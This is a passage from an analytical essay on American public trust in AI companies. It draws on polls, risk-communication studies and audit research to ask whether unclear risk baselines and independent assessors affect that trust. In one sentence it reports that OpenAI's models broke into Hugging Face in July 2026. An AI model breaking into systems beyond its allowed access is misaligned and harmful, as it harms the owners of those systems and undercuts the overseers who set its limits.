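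Laughlin's figures show a similar split. On balance, Americans expect AI to improve healthcare (by a margin of 14 points) and their daily lives (7 points), but to harm democracy (16 points) and privacy (24 points). They also tend to trust themselves to use AI responsibly (16 points) but not AI companies (14 points).

People judge their own chatbot largely by using it, but they learn about AI's effects on society mostly from the news. Tyler and Cook (1984) found that media reports changed people's views of the risk to society more than their views of the risk to themselves. An AI company's warning could therefore make the public more worried about AI without persuading many people to use it less.

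The personal ratings are not very robust, though. A result of 50% to 49% is a tie, and in Quinnipiac's poll 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good. ABC News asked whether AI is good for people now and Quinnipiac asked what it will do, so some people may be content with AI today but afraid of what comes later. The gains may also be uneven. In Laughlin's survey, people earning $100,000 or more trust AI companies by a net 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 distrust them by a net 22.

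People can also use a product they don't trust. In a February YouGov (2026) poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% did both (63 + 58 − 100). A developer can't take having millions of regular users as a sign that they trust how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Do people think the companies are candid?

Laughlin's report comes closest to answering this. On 6 May, Morning Consult showed 1,048 American adults a list of statements about AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about their products' limitations and potential risks, while 33% agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns.

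At least 54% of people agreed with neither statement about candour (100 − 13 − 33), so many may have no firm view. The figures therefore don't mean that 87% think the companies are hiding something. Among people who do have a firm view, critics clearly outnumber defenders. Even the most popular positive statement, that the companies make information easier to access, had only 31% agreement.

Few people can have based their view of an AI company on a risk report. In March and April, 73% of Americans had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, and the average share with no opinion for ten leading AI brands was 58%. Most people hear about release statements from journalists or friends, if at all. An unclear baseline in a system card could still mislead them if a reporter misunderstands it and passes on the mistake.

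People are sceptical about the promised benefits too. In the ABC poll, 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 38% saw little or no chance. For new jobs, the figures were 13% and 52%.

### Why trust may be easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic asked students how 45 invented news events would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had a much larger effect than good news, such as a year without safety problems. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle. He thought that people give more weight to accidents and lies, and notice them more easily than the many days when nothing goes wrong. Distrust also tends to last, because people avoid those they distrust and so have few experiences that might change their minds.

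Later researchers found that the asymmetry did not always hold. White and Eiser (2005) showed that it depended on how specific the news was and how dangerous the industry seemed. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear opinions for or against it interpreted news to fit those opinions. People with views in the middle still gave bad news more weight, as Slovic would have predicted.

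If this applies to AI, the many Americans who have no opinion of a company like Anthropic are most likely to react more strongly to its failures than to its successes. Committed enthusiasts and opponents may hardly react to either.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked people about the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each one, and how much they trusted the authorities responsible for it. When people knew little about a technology or activity, those with more trust saw smaller risks and larger benefits. Trust made no significant difference when people knew a lot, presumably because they could judge for themselves.

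People probably know enough to judge some questions about AI but not others. Gallup found that 70% of Americans consider themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. Many of them can probably judge whether a chatbot writes good letters, but hardly any know whether a model could help someone make a virus. If Siegrist and Cvetkovich's result applies to AI, trust in the developer should matter much more for the second question, the kind safety frameworks deal with.

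People's attitudes to a technology may also shape their trust. In another British study of genetically modified food, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) found that trust in regulators seemed to be more a result of people's general attitude to the food than a cause of it. If the same is true of AI, someone who dislikes it because it threatens her job may distrust every statement its makers publish, however clear.

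### Does an unclear baseline cause distrust?

Suppose a company says its new model adds "little" risk, and a reader later learns that the company was comparing it with a competitor's equally dangerous model. The statement was true, but she may feel tricked. If Slovic is right, she may lose more trust in the company than she would have gained from a clear statement.

The best evidence that clarity affects trust comes from research on vaccines. In 2021, Petersen, Bor and colleagues ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, published as *Transparent Communication About Negative Features of COVID-19 Vaccines Decreases Acceptance but Increases Trust*. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, while others read specific information about its good or bad features. Reading about specific drawbacks made people less willing to have the vaccine but raised their trust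 in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to have it, and left them with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

In *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), British participants read either a persuasive text or a balanced one that covered risks, benefits and uncertainties. On average, they found the two equally trustworthy for Covid vaccines but trusted the balanced text more for nuclear power. Those who started out neutral or negative preferred the balanced version on both subjects. But readers of the persuasive text on nuclear power were more likely to vote for it. A developer that wants public support for a release may therefore be tempted to use the less trusted message.

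The vaccine results make it plausible that vague statements about AI reduce trust, but they don't prove it. Participants were judging health authorities, which were not selling the vaccine. Both experiments also changed more than the baseline, because a balanced text differs from a persuasive one in tone and content as well as in its comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues showed that detailed warnings lower people's trust in chatbots, but they did not study how a company describes its own release. Nobody in the AI experiments read about the same frontier model compared with different baselines and then rated their trust in its developer. It is therefore reasonable to guess that unclear comparisons reduce trust in AI companies, but this has not been established.

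A direct test would be fairly cheap. Using the invented figures for a company's fourth model, researchers could tell one group that it adds 0.5 percentage points of risk compared with a competitor's model, and another that it adds 7 points compared with the world before AI. A third group would read only that the model adds "little" marginal risk. Everyone would rate their trust in the company, see the full table of baselines, and rate it again. If trust fell furthest in the third group, the missing baseline would probably be the reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about:

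2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people

Three groups would need roughly 1,200 people, about half as many as ABC News polled in October.

### What else could explain the distrust?

Americans had many other reasons to distrust AI companies in 2026. Comparing countries shows that trust can depend heavily on things other than the companies' documents. OpenAI publishes the same system cards for India, the United States and Canada, but in Laughlin's report, net trust in ChatGPT (the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it) is 72.5 points in India, 18 in the United States and only 3 in Canada. Some of the gap may come from how people in different countries answer surveys, but this is less likely to explain why net trust rose by 9.9 points in India and 4.6 in Britain in the year to April 2026, and fell by 1.4 in the United States.

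Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, with more scepticism in North America and Europe. Unclear documents can't easily explain why Canadians and Indians differ so much, though they might lower trust by a similar amount everywhere.

Some people may distrust AI companies because of what their products have done. Average net trust in ten AI brands in the United States doubled from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with news of layoffs blamed on AI, chatbots' effects on mental health, privacy breaches, and deepfakes. Because these overlapped, it is impossible to tell which of them mattered.

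The incidents that worried safety researchers most came too late to cause that fall. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September in the balance between people who expected more harm in their daily lives and those who expected more good, despite the break-in. The public may have been pessimistic already, or the incident may have changed opinions on questions that Quinnipiac did not repeat.

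Fear of losing work probably causes more distrust than unclear comparisons do. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose by 13 points to 75%, while the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. This doesn't prove that fear about jobs reduced trust, since young people might have become gloomier about AI in general. But no baseline in a risk report would reassure Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), who expects driverless trucks to run on the motorway day and night.

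American attitudes also differ by party. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that all the AI firms in its survey except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". In Laughlin's figures, Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Gallup, however, found that trust fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%. It asked about businesses' use of AI, not about AI brands, so both results could be right.

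Unclear wording could make political differences worse. In Budescu's climate study, politics affected how people read vague words. If the same is true for AI, a Democrat who distrusts AI companies might take "low" to mean one in 100, while a Republican takes it to mean one in 10,000. Wording alone can't explain why the parties disagree, though, since both can read the same risk reports.

The companies' commercial interests may be the hardest problem for them to solve with better writing. In Laughlin's survey, 31% of respondents agreed that AI companies put profit before the public good. Someone who believes this may dismiss reassurance as sales talk and suspect that warnings are marketing too. Stating the baseline for a comparison would help that person understand the claim but give them little reason to believe it.

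### Who would people believe?

An outside assessor has less to gain from a release than the developer, and the public likes the idea of outside control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies had authority, and whether regulation was national or international. People chose proposals that favoured safety roughly 56% of the time and those that favoured innovation 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preference for government over company authority was about a quarter as large, and in Brazil people slightly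 preferred to let companies regulate themselves. People's trust in technology firms was not significantly linked to their support for regulation, so a company that won the public's trust might still face the same demand for rules.

It is less clear whom the public would trust to do the checking. Euronews reports that only 36% of respondents wanted an independent expert body to set the rules for AI. In the ABC poll, two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, but about half trusted neither party to handle it. In Laughlin's survey, Americans trusted the federal government less than AI companies to use AI responsibly, with net distrust of 28 points for the government and 14 for the companies.

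According to Fortune (2025), a survey by the public relations firm Edelman found that people were twice as likely to trust "someone like me" as a chief executive or a government leader to tell the truth about AI. Respondents may have meant that their friends are honest, rather than that their friends know whether a model can make a virus.

In Slovic's experiment, the only good news about the nuclear plant that substantially raised students' trust was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. This suggests a way to combine independence with people the neighbours would trust. The organisations now assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have no such power, so they may do less for public trust. However, the students were only predicting their reactions and might have reacted differently to a real board.

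There is some experimental evidence on AI itself. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people about AI systems with and without a label showing the system had passed an audit. The label increased trust and willingness to use the AI, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences. The study covered systems people might choose to use, not frontier models whose release could affect everyone, and it did not test whether people could tell a rigorous audit from a superficial one.

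A label can raise trust in a system whether or not the system deserves it. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be to trust those who are trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable, and to distrust the rest, rather than simply to increase trust. To do that, people need information they can assess, not just more information.

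Suppose a developer publishes ten claims about a model, and three of them are misleading. Readers who believe all ten are misled three times, while readers who can check the claims believe only the other seven. A poll would record less trust among the readers who checked, although their trust is better placed. A drop in measured trust after an audit could therefore mean that the audit helped readers reject misleading claims.

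Whether an audit makes a company more trustworthy depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that emissions were within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

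The AI companies' arrangements look more like the old system in Gujarat. OpenAI chose its four assessors, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's August review. The assessors may still have been honest, and METR has a reputation to protect, but the public can't easily tell how they would act if a finding threatened an important launch. A government could assign assessors at random and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, though few organisations have the necessary skills yet. Until then, people will probably trust an assessor's approval more once that assessor has published a finding that made a company cancel a launch.
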